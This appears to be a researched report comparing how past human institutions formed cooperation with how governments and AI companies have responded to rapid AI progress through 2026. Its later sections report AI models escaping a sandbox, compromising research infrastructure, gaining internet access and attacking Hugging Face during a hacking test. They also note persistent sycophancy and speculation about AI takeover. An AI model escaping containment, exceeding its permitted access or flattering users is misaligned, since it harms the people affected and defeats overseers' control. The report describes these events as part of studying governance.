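Wilson, Madhavan and colleagues (2023), in *Multilevel cultural evolution*, agree that cooperation at any scale requires selection at that scale, but they don't think a planet needs rivals for this, because people can deliberately vary, select and copy practices. When a worker at a Toyota plant reports a fault, colleagues try possible solutions, watch how each affects the whole plant, and keep what works. Similarly, governments could test policies in some places, judge them by the welfare of the whole planet, and spread the best.

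This answers the objection about other planets but does not solve the free-rider problem. Toyota's managers can tell everyone to adopt a repair, but a country that expects to lose from a policy can refuse it. Wilson and colleagues rely on Ostrom's principles for sharing a resource, which include a clear purpose, fair decisions and ways to restrain selfish members. They consider the principles as relevant to nations as to villagers. Their main new evidence is a survey in which people rated a workplace and one other group they knew well. Groups that followed the principles more closely also performed better, but this is little evidence that nearly 200 governments would adopt them. Two of the paper's authors founded ProSocial World, an organisation that promotes this approach.

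Richerson and his colleagues also emphasise purpose. According to *Evolution and sustainability* (Søgaard Jørgensen, Weinberger and Waring, 2024), they distinguish blind forces, such as chance and natural selection, from learning and creativity. They argue that people used these abilities to exploit resources for short-term gain and could now use them for long-term goals. Søgaard Jørgensen and his co-authors also describe a kind of selection that works on a single system: a system that keeps collapsing and reorganising will eventually settle into a form that lasts. Waring and colleagues consider this far too slow to matter.

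Some norms have spread around much of the world without a treaty or a rival. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* gives the example of smaller families, and argues that China's one-child policy was unnecessary because birth rates were already falling quickly when it began. But parents who choose to have fewer children usually do so because it suits them, so this norm had no free-rider problem to overcome.

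### Peace between neighbours

Fry, Souillac and colleagues (2021), in *Societies within peace systems avoid war and build positive intergroup relationships*, studied peace systems, which are clusters of neighbouring societies that don't go to war with one another. They found 16 well-documented cases. One is a group of ten tribes in Brazil's Upper Xingu region, and another is the Nordic countries, which have not fought one another since 1815. They compared the 16 peace systems with 30 cases drawn at random from a standard anthropological sample, scoring each from 1 to 4 on eight features that might keep the peace.

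The peace systems scored higher on six features, including a shared identity, economic and other ties, and leaders who promote peace. Norms against war, another of the six, averaged 3.70 in the peace systems and 2.75 in the comparison group. In a machine-learning analysis, these norms were the most useful feature for telling the two groups apart. The groups did not clearly differ in shared governing institutions or ways of managing conflict, perhaps because small bands and tribes have less need of formal institutions.

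The result for norms is partly circular, because Fry and colleagues chose the societies because they did not fight. *The Evolutionary-Ecological Basis of Xenophilia*, a paper on friendliness between groups, warns that all these features are only correlates of peace and that their causes remain unresolved. Fry and colleagues' study also can't show how long such systems take to form, since several of them, including the Xingu, were already peaceful when anyone first described them. Where historical records exist, a shared identity seems to have developed gradually after unification.

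Outside enemies are also common in that record. Fry and colleagues acknowledge that fear of foreign powers helped unite the Swiss cantons, the Italian states and the first thirteen American states. The five Iroquois nations of North America made a peace that lasted over 300 years, but they fought devastating wars against their neighbours in the seventeenth century. Some of these systems also involved conquest. Fry and colleagues count Switzerland from 1848 and the United States from 1865, and in both countries one side had just won a civil war.

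The Upper Xingu tribes are a better example of peace without a common enemy. Carneiro, who worked among them in the 1950s, thought they had no common government because they rarely had to band together for defence. Keeping the peace can be easier than contributing to a shared project, because a tribe that stops raiding saves some of its own people's lives as long as its neighbours stop too.

The European Union is the only clear case in the study where leaders deliberately used trade to build peace. Six countries agreed to pool their coal and steel industries in 1951, six years after the Second World War. But they also faced an outside threat from the Soviet Union, and American aid and troops made cooperation safer.

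### Fewer cultures, weaker selection

Waring and colleagues think rivalry between groups stands in the way of a global society, but the economist Robin Hanson worries that the world already has too little cultural variety. In *Our Big Oops*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that cultures stay well adapted only if there are many different ones, the worst die out, and their environment and norms change slowly enough for selection to keep up.

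Hanson says that three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease often removed those that had gone wrong. The remaining cultures have since merged into a few hundred national cultures and then into one culture shared by the world's elites. The world economy now doubles in less than twenty years, and cultures hardly ever die. The main form of selection left is that some groups have more children than others, which takes centuries to have much effect. He sees low birth rates as the most plausible sign that norms are drifting in a harmful direction.

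*Cultural Network Structure* argues that the number of cultures matters less than whether people mostly copy others in their own cluster. This creates a dilemma for anyone who wants cooperation to spread quickly, because close contact helps a good institution spread but also removes the differences that would show whether another was better. If every country adopted the same rules, nobody could compare them with an alternative.

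Hanson offers an argument without measurements, and some of the evidence is against him. For example, countries still differ in how strict their norms are, and those differences largely persisted from the early 2000s to 2020. Groups can also correct mistakes without dying out, as the fishers of Alanya did. His argument is most convincing for harmful norms that people don't recognise as harmful or can't abandon alone. A global agreement on one problem would do little to reduce variety, because it would leave countries free to differ in everything else.

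### Extending the curve to a world state

According to Chase-Dunn's *World State Formation* (1990), Carneiro estimated in 1978 that independent polities had become larger and fewer over the past ten thousand years. He extended the trend of the last two thousand years and predicted a world state, most probably by about 2300.

Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, measured polities in historical atlases and calculated their effective number, which is the inverse of the concentration measure that Cederman and colleagues used for Europe:

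N = 1 / Σ sᵢ²

Here sᵢ is each polity's share of the world's land or people. By area, the effective number fell from close to a million to 24 over 5,000 years. By population, it fell from about a thousand to 15. Taagepera assumed that each number falls by a constant percentage per year and that both reach 1 at the same time, since a state that held all the land would also hold all the people. His model is

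N(area) = N₀² e^(2k(t − t₀)) and N(population) = N₀ e^(k(t − t₀))

where N₀ is the effective number by population at a starting date t₀, and k is negative. The two curves reach 1 around the year 4000. In a later version, Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, get about 3700 from area and 5000 from population.

These dates run from 2300 to 5000, so the method is of little use for predicting when a world state might form. The model also fits the present poorly. It implies that the number by population should be the square root of the number by area. The number by area is 24, so the number by population should be about 5, but it is 15.

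Polities also grew unevenly. Taagepera found three sudden increases in their size, around 3000 BCE, 600 BCE and 1600 CE, and Chase-Dunn compares the trend to a staircase. A curve fitted to so few steps can't predict when the next one will come. The average state shrank when Europe's colonies gained independence. *Global State Formation* treats this as masking the long trend, but the trend may have ended.

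Most importantly, past growth depended heavily on conquest. Nuclear weapons make it very dangerous for one great power to conquer another, and states have often allied against a would-be conqueror. The political scientist David Wilkinson, cited by Chase-Dunn, counted about 23 empires that conquered all their significant rivals, and they lasted about 200 years on average. But the present system of competing states, which Wilkinson dates from 235 CE, has lasted longer than any other he could measure.

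A world state might not last or sustain cooperation well. The median large polity stayed above half its peak size for only 130 years, and Taagepera found no change in this duration over 5,000 years. Wilkinson found that such empires had less war but were more repressive and less innovative than systems of competing states.

### How long three global agreements took

Governments have cooperated on particular problems without merging. The table measures each founding time from the earliest clear warning, or from the first proposal if the danger was old.

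| Problem | Starting point | Founding | Works across the world | Founding time | Spread time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | 1974, chemists warn about CFCs | 1987, Montreal Protocol | 2010, deadline for developing countries to end CFC production | 13 years | 23 years |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945, first bombs | 1968, Non-Proliferation Treaty | Incomplete; China and France join in 1992 | 23 years | At least 24 years |
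| Smallpox | 1958, Soviet proposal to eradicate it | 1967, intensified global campaign | 1977, last natural case | 9 years | 10 years |

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In March 1985 governments signed a general convention that set no limits on CFCs, and two months later British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol only two years after that report, but diplomats had been negotiating since before the discovery.

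The Montreal Protocol initially required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. As evidence accumulated and substitutes improved, governments tightened it in 1990 and 1992, and rich countries had to stop producing CFCs by 1996. Developing countries received more time, as well as money from a common fund. Every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty by 2009. The ozone hole will take until about the 2060s to recover, because the gases remain in the atmosphere for decades.

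The treaty succeeded partly because the incentives were unusually good. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the United States would gain about 65 times what it spent on the cuts even if it acted alone. DuPont, an American company that made roughly a quarter of the world's CFCs, expected to sell the substitutes. American producers preferred a treaty to a national law because it would bind their European competitors too. Members could not trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out lost access to most of the market. The trade ban worked like the cow pen in Nepal. In 2018 scientists reported that someone was still making a banned CFC, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell sharply after the Chinese government cracked down.

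Nuclear controls took longer because the most powerful countries were rivals. The United Nations set up a commission on atomic energy in January 1946, five months after Hiroshima. The United States proposed that an international authority control dangerous nuclear work, but would give up its own bombs only after the controls were in place. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its first bomb in 1949. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957, and a treaty banned most kinds of nuclear test in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to war.

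By then both superpowers wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them. In return, they could get help with civilian nuclear power, and the five recognised nuclear states promised to work towards disarmament. Rivalry between the blocs helped in one respect, because a superpower's protection was cheaper for its allies than building their own bombs. West Germany and Japan relied on American protection.

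In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably deserves some of the credit, though many countries might never have built a bomb anyway. India, Pakistan and Israel did not join, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty also did little to restrain the countries that already had weapons, since the world's stockpile grew until the mid-1980s.

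Smallpox was an ancient disease, and a vaccine had existed since 1796. The Soviet Union proposed a global eradication campaign in 1958, and the World Health Organization agreed the following year but gave the campaign little money. Serious work began in 1967, when the disease still killed about 2 million people a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

The campaign also shows how the process Wilson and colleagues describe can work globally. Late in 1966, health workers in eastern Nigeria ran short of vaccine, so they vaccinated only people near known cases. This stopped the outbreaks, and other countries adopted the method. But in parts of South Asia, some teams vaccinated people by force.

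Smallpox had no animal host, and its rash made cases easy to find. The eradication campaign cost only about $300 million in all, and the United States had been spending about half that every year to keep the disease out. A rich country could not safely stop vaccinating until the poorest country was free of smallpox, so it had a strong reason to pay for work abroad. The superpowers cooperated, too. The Soviet Union donated over a billion doses of vaccine, and an American, Donald Henderson, led the campaign.

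None of these agreements needed an enemy from outside humanity, but all involved some rivalry. The superpowers competed for influence, and chemical companies for markets. In all three cases, a few powerful countries expected to benefit even after paying a large share of the costs. This mattered more than the number of countries involved. The global ozone treaty took 13 years to establish, whereas Maine's lobster fishers took about forty to agree on trap limits, which would have hurt some of them much more than others.

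These successes also leave out global efforts that failed or fell short. The World Health Organization launched a campaign to eradicate malaria in 1955 and gave up the goal in 1969, after mosquitoes had become resistant to insecticide and money had run short. Governments signed a framework treaty on climate change in 1992, five years after the Montreal Protocol, but the world now emits over 50% more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than it did in 1990. Fossil fuels had no cheap substitute in 1992, major exporters stood to lose heavily, and the treaty did not penalise countries that did nothing.

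## How fast is AI advancing, and how fast are institutions responding?

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 made AI an urgent matter for most governments. They have since founded institutions for AI much faster than they did for ozone or nuclear weapons. But few of them yet control what developers do, and no binding agreement on AI covers both the United States and China. Meanwhile, AI has improved so much that some forecasters expect it to outdo the best human AI researchers in 2027.

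### The pace of AI

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests of AI into a single index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Models without this training gained 6 points a year. Experts disagree about whether progress has sped up again in 2026, now that AI does much of the work of building new AI, a process usually called recursive self-improvement.

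In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. In November it published a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

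Some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing better tasks to hand over. If agents succeed at 80 per cent of easy tasks and 10 per cent of hard ones, raising the share of easy tasks from a fifth to half lifts the success rate from 24 to 45 per cent, even though the agents are no better. OpenAI acknowledges that its mix of tasks changed, and the published figures can't separate the effect of that change from improvement in the agents.

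The best outside evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

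Google DeepMind reported the opposite in October. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and DeepMind attributed an unusually strong new model to more computing power and investment. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, gives some of the underlying figures. AI completed 91.3 per cent of DeepMind's code changes, but only 11.9 per cent of the changes submitted for merging went through with fewer than three rounds of human instruction.

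A standard formula from computing, Amdahl's law, helps to explain how AI can write nearly all the code without speeding up research much. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If agents make 30 per cent of a laboratory's work ten times faster, the laboratory as a whole speeds up by a factor of only 1.37. If they do the same for 60 per cent of the work, the factor is 2.17. DeepMind and Anthropic could therefore have similar tools and report very different results, depending on how much of their research still has to wait for human decisions or long computer experiments. The two companies also measured progress in different ways.

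DeepMind's position became less clear in November, when its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He said this in an interview and gave no new measurements, so the October figures remain the better evidence about DeepMind, though they don't show what is happening at Anthropic.

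### Forecasts for 2027 and beyond

METR's assessment led the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to bring its dates forward sharply. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) starts from the 80 per cent of Anthropic's extra speed that METR attributes to AI. The extra speed is 0.9 times the historical rate, and AI's share of it is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times normal, which is also the group's own estimate.

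Their main milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, which they define as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the best human researchers working without AI. They used several methods to estimate when it would arrive.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, limited to runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
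| Extending the recent trend in AI's judgement about research | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

All of them now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The methods mostly agree, but at least three depend on data from Anthropic, so an error in METR's estimate would affect them together.

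The AI Futures Project's dates have moved a lot this year. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The dates hardly changed in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August. At that time, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Since one assessment moved the forecast this far, the next could move it back. The group describes its analysis of why the model failed as highly preliminary.

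However, recent forecasts have more often been too slow than too fast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that expert forecasters and the public underestimated progress most. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. If the same ratio held for OpenAI's target of an automated researcher, which was 18 months away when the company restated it in September, the researcher would arrive between March 2028 and March 2031. Even people who expect rapid progress disagree about its timing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence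 by 2030. Many others doubt these dates.

### Four years of laws and agreements

The table lists the main public responses since ChatGPT's release. It includes China and California because many of the leading developers are based there and both have passed binding rules.

| Measure | Founded | Months after ChatGPT | Legal force | Reach | State of operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's rules on generative AI | August 2023 | 9 | Binding | National | Working, for services open to the public |
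| First AI Safety Summit | November 2023 | 11 | Voluntary | International | Working, as a series of meetings |
| EU AI Act | August 2024 | 20 | Binding | 27 countries | Partly working |
| Council of Europe convention | September 2024 | 21 | Binding once ratified | International | No ratifications in its first year |
| UN scientific panel | August 2025 | 33 | Advisory | International | Members in place since February 2026 |
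| California's law on frontier AI | September 2025 | 34 | Binding | One US state | In force from January 2026 |
| White House Accord | September 2026 | 46 | Voluntary | National | First deadlines at the end of December 2026 |

The first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England, reached agreement quickly because the agreement required little of the countries that signed. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Governments met again in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. In Paris in 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement.

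The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release, and the Act entered into force 39 months after the proposal. Its rules then began to apply in stages. Bans on a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, applied from February 2025. Since August 2025, makers of general-purpose models have had to document them, and makers of the most powerful models have also had to assess and reduce serious risks. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine makers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

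The rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, were also due to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards weren't ready, and in 2026 both the European Parliament and the member states backed later dates. The rules would now start in December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Three of the four forecasts above put the superhuman AI researcher at about December 2027 or earlier. The Act also largely exempts research on models before they reach the market, the stage at which AI helps to build its successors.

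The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it on the first day. It takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three of the Council's members, have ratified it.

The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel in August 2025 to summarise the evidence on AI every year. It appointed the members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. Governments don't have to act on what the panel reports.

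The United States has both introduced and revoked AI rules. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order 15 months later, on his first day back in office. California then passed its own law, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards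 for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If the companies meet the first deadline, the accord will have produced its first visible results within about three months of signing.

### Pauses inside companies

Companies have responded to danger within days because their managers can order staff to stop. On 20 July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service it used for training and restored it with much tighter restrictions. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment where developers run models they don't fully trust. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, on its latest models for two weeks.

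OpenAI's figures show how little a narrow restriction can slow research overall. On 7 August the company limited work on its Astra models after early signs that they might be dangerously good at hacking. In the following week, the computing power allocated to these models fell by 59.2 per cent, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of that cut. These numbers imply that Astra had used about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent. Researchers found other uses for the machines, much as fishers barred from one stock may turn to another.

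In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Days later, the chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff about coordinating a pause with rival laboratories. Siddiqui (2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*) thought agreement would be difficult, and no joint pause followed.

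OpenAI instead acted alone, pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. During the pause it also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company's head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI described the safeguards it now uses. Frontier training has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

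These measures took effect across the company within weeks, much faster than any government has managed. But they cover only one company, which decides when to pause and resume. A company that pauses alone also gives its rivals time to catch up, so it has a reason to keep the pause short.

Anthropic has written limits into its own policy, including an early warning threshold for AI that automates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, a conclusion Anthropic had not reached. This shows the difficulty of having a company judge whether its own rule applies. Outside review helps, although Anthropic could decide how much of the evidence METR published.

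### An argument over speed limits

In November the leaders of both companies proposed limits that would apply to more than one developer. Altman had already asked the UN Security Council for global standards on 23 September (Stanciuc 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*).

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged Congress to make any company that trains a breakthrough model wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, according to Huxiu. On the same day Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but only for companies that could show adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Pachocki suggested perplexity as the measure.

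Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the actual words of a passage the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gave three words the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it chose each time among four equally likely words. Lower scores are better, so a limit would bar any model from scoring below a set value until its developer has shown that it is safe.

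Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit based on it would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without improving its predictions of text. His objection is strong, because a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

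Amodei's proposal avoids this problem by counting days, but someone would have to decide which models are breakthroughs and check that companies aren't using frozen models internally. A law passed by Congress also wouldn't bind developers in China. Still, the exchange moved from a proposal to published data in four days, while Maine's lobster fishers argued for decades over how many traps to allow, even though anyone could count them.

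### Founding and spread times so far

The founding time for AI depends on what kind of institution we count. The first binding national rules took 9 months, the first international declaration took 11, and the first binding law covering several countries took 20. The United States took 46 months to reach a voluntary national accord with AI developers. The ozone treaty took 13 years and the nuclear treaty 23, but those treaties set limits that governments had agreed to enforce. After four years, there is still no comparable treaty on advanced AI.

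Most of these responses don't yet have a complete spread time. If there are no further delays, the EU will take four years, from August 2024 to August 2028, to bring all the main parts of its law into operation in 27 countries. China's rules and California's law took only months to come into force, but each applies in a single jurisdiction. OpenAI's new controls took weeks but apply only to OpenAI.

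The Council of Europe convention will not take effect until enough countries ratify it. The White House Accord's audits and minimum standards are still promises, with the first due on 31 December. The UN panel has members but no power over developers. No government or group of companies has adopted the proposed cooling-off period or limits on capability.

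## How does AI differ from the shocks of the past?

Governments and companies have responded to AI faster than people responded to most earlier shocks, but those shocks are a guide to what comes next only if AI resembles them. AI differs in its speed, in how many failures people can learn from, in how much warning they get and in how few organisations control it. It can also take part in human affairs. Researchers disagree about whether these differences make cooperation harder or easier.

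### A century of change in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could soon produce a century of technological progress in a decade. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5 per cent a year, and they estimate that the total mental work done by AI grows more than 500 times as fast. Once AI does about as much research as people do, total research effort will grow at close to AI's rate.

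To show what this would mean, they replay the last century at ten times the speed, starting in 1925. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real crisis, thought a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

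People still have to sleep, talk and change their minds while everything else speeds up, and many institutions keep fixed schedules, so history would not simply take the same course in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this mismatch to living through the last century while awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day.

The cost of a slow response is easy to calculate:

change during the response = years taken × speed-up

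At ten times the old pace, a response that takes five years spans fifty years' worth of change. The table applies the same calculation to some earlier responses.

| Response | Time it took | Change during it at ten times the speed | Time allowed for an equally prompt response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, from the first warning | 13 years | 130 years' worth | 16 months |
| Prussia's universal military service, from its defeat | 8 years | 80 years' worth | 10 months |
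| EU AI Act, from entry into force to its last main part | 4 years | 40 years' worth | 5 months |
| China's rules on generative AI, from ChatGPT's release | 9 months | 7.5 years' worth | 4 weeks |

Even China's rules would be slow by this standard. AI could speed up rule-making too, but the formula for partial speed-ups limits how much this would help. The EU's AI Act took 39 months from proposal to entry into force. If AI did half of that work ten times faster, the process would still take 21 months, during which about 18 years' worth of change would occur.

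However, the tenfold figure is a forecast. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked researchers what would follow once machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance that technological progress would become dramatically faster within two years of that point, and an 80 per cent chance within thirty. The survey predates most of the recent acceleration inside AI companies, so it is weak evidence for a slow transition. If change were only twice as fast as before, a five-year response would span ten years' worth of change, which is uncomfortable but not unusual.

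The long founding times of past institutions also overstate how much work they needed. Maine's lobster fishers were deadlocked for most of the forty years they took, and Congress passed Roosevelt's banking law in five days because others had already drafted many of its ideas. This is the best reason to hope that cooperation can emerge quickly, but it depends on early preparation. MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to start designing rules now for areas that have hardly any, such as property in space and the rights of digital minds.

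### Learning from failures

Competition between groups improved institutions because surviving groups could replace those that failed, but as Waring and his colleagues point out, humanity has only one planet. If humanity ran the same risk of destruction as a New Guinea clan, about 10 per cent per generation, its chance of lasting seven generations would be 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent.

A mistake could also be permanent without killing anyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse think rapid change makes a world government more likely, either because one country outgrows the rest or because rivals agree to form one to avoid a race. Its first constitution might last for an extremely long time because it would have no competing states. Past regimes fell partly because their supporters changed their minds, but a regime that relied on AI could keep copying the same loyal system.

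On the other hand, most AI failures so far have been local. Companies can learn from one another's accidents, and the EU, China and California are trying different rules at the same time, much as neighbouring villages did. But this helps only if people can work out what went wrong. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the companion website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI companies usually can't. When a model misbehaves, they retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding the cause. The page's example is sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, which persisted in August 2025, months after highly publicised cases that ended in psychosis and suicide.

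*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) lists several arrangements that AI developers and governments could adapt from fields that have already had disasters. Under the International Health Regulations, countries must report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear incidents, so officials don't have to argue about terms in an emergency. But the people who built these systems had decades of practice, and usually a disaster to prompt them. The paper warns that AI needs such arrangements before a comparable disaster happens.

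### What counts as a warning

*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) notes that it took the First World War to produce the League of Nations and the Second to produce the United Nations. It treats climate change as a discouraging precedent, since governments have struggled to act even on a slow danger that scientists largely agree about, whereas AI moves fast and experts disagree about its dangers. Interest also faded quickly after the first AI summit. Britain and the United States renamed their AI safety institutes, and the 2025 summit replaced "safety" with "action" in its name.

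Two nuclear accidents suggest that harm is more likely to lead to an international agreement when it crosses borders. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, and the United States tightened its own rules, but no treaty followed. In April 1986 the explosion at Chernobyl spread fallout across Europe. Within five months, governments had adopted two treaties, one on warning other countries of an accident and one on helping them. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had experts who could draft the treaties, and its members included the Soviet Union. Even so, governments did not adopt a treaty on the safety of the reactors themselves until 1994.

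AI has already had something like a small accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software when the models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew who was responsible. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that many observers called the attack a warning shot and the first real case of AI escaping human control, though the immediate damage was limited. Others disagreed, including Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), who denied that the agent had run amok: "It was asked to do something, and it did it."

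The White House at first said it was monitoring the incident (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*). The president signed a voluntary accord with the companies ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, but we can't tell from the timing whether the incident hastened it. The harm was much closer to Three Mile Island's than to Chernobyl's, so a voluntary agreement within one country is about what we would expect from the nuclear cases.

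A bigger warning might not help either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a disaster hurts everyone, whoever causes it. In a simplified version, a developer compares going first with letting its rival go first:

advantage of going first = p₁W − p₂S + (p₁ − p₂)D

Here p₁ is the chance that all goes well if the developer goes first, p₂ is the chance if its rival does, W is the prize for winning, S is what the loser gets and D is the loss from a disaster. Suppose W is 100 and S is 0. If both chances are 90 per cent, the advantage of going first is 90 whether D is 100 or 1,000, because the risk of disaster is the same whoever goes first. If the developer thinks its rival is more careless and puts p₂ at 80 per cent, the advantage rises from 100 to 190 as D goes from 100 to 1,000. In that case, a frightening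 accident that raises the developer's estimate of D gives it more reason to hurry.

The formula leaves out the possibility that neither developer builds the system. If there is a 10 per cent chance of a disaster with a loss of 1,000, even the winner's expected payoff is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10, so both developers would be better off if neither built it. A warning can therefore make a binding agreement more attractive even though it gives neither side a reason to stop alone. The paper similarly concludes that a warning works only if it is severe enough to make governments change the payoffs, for example through legal liability.

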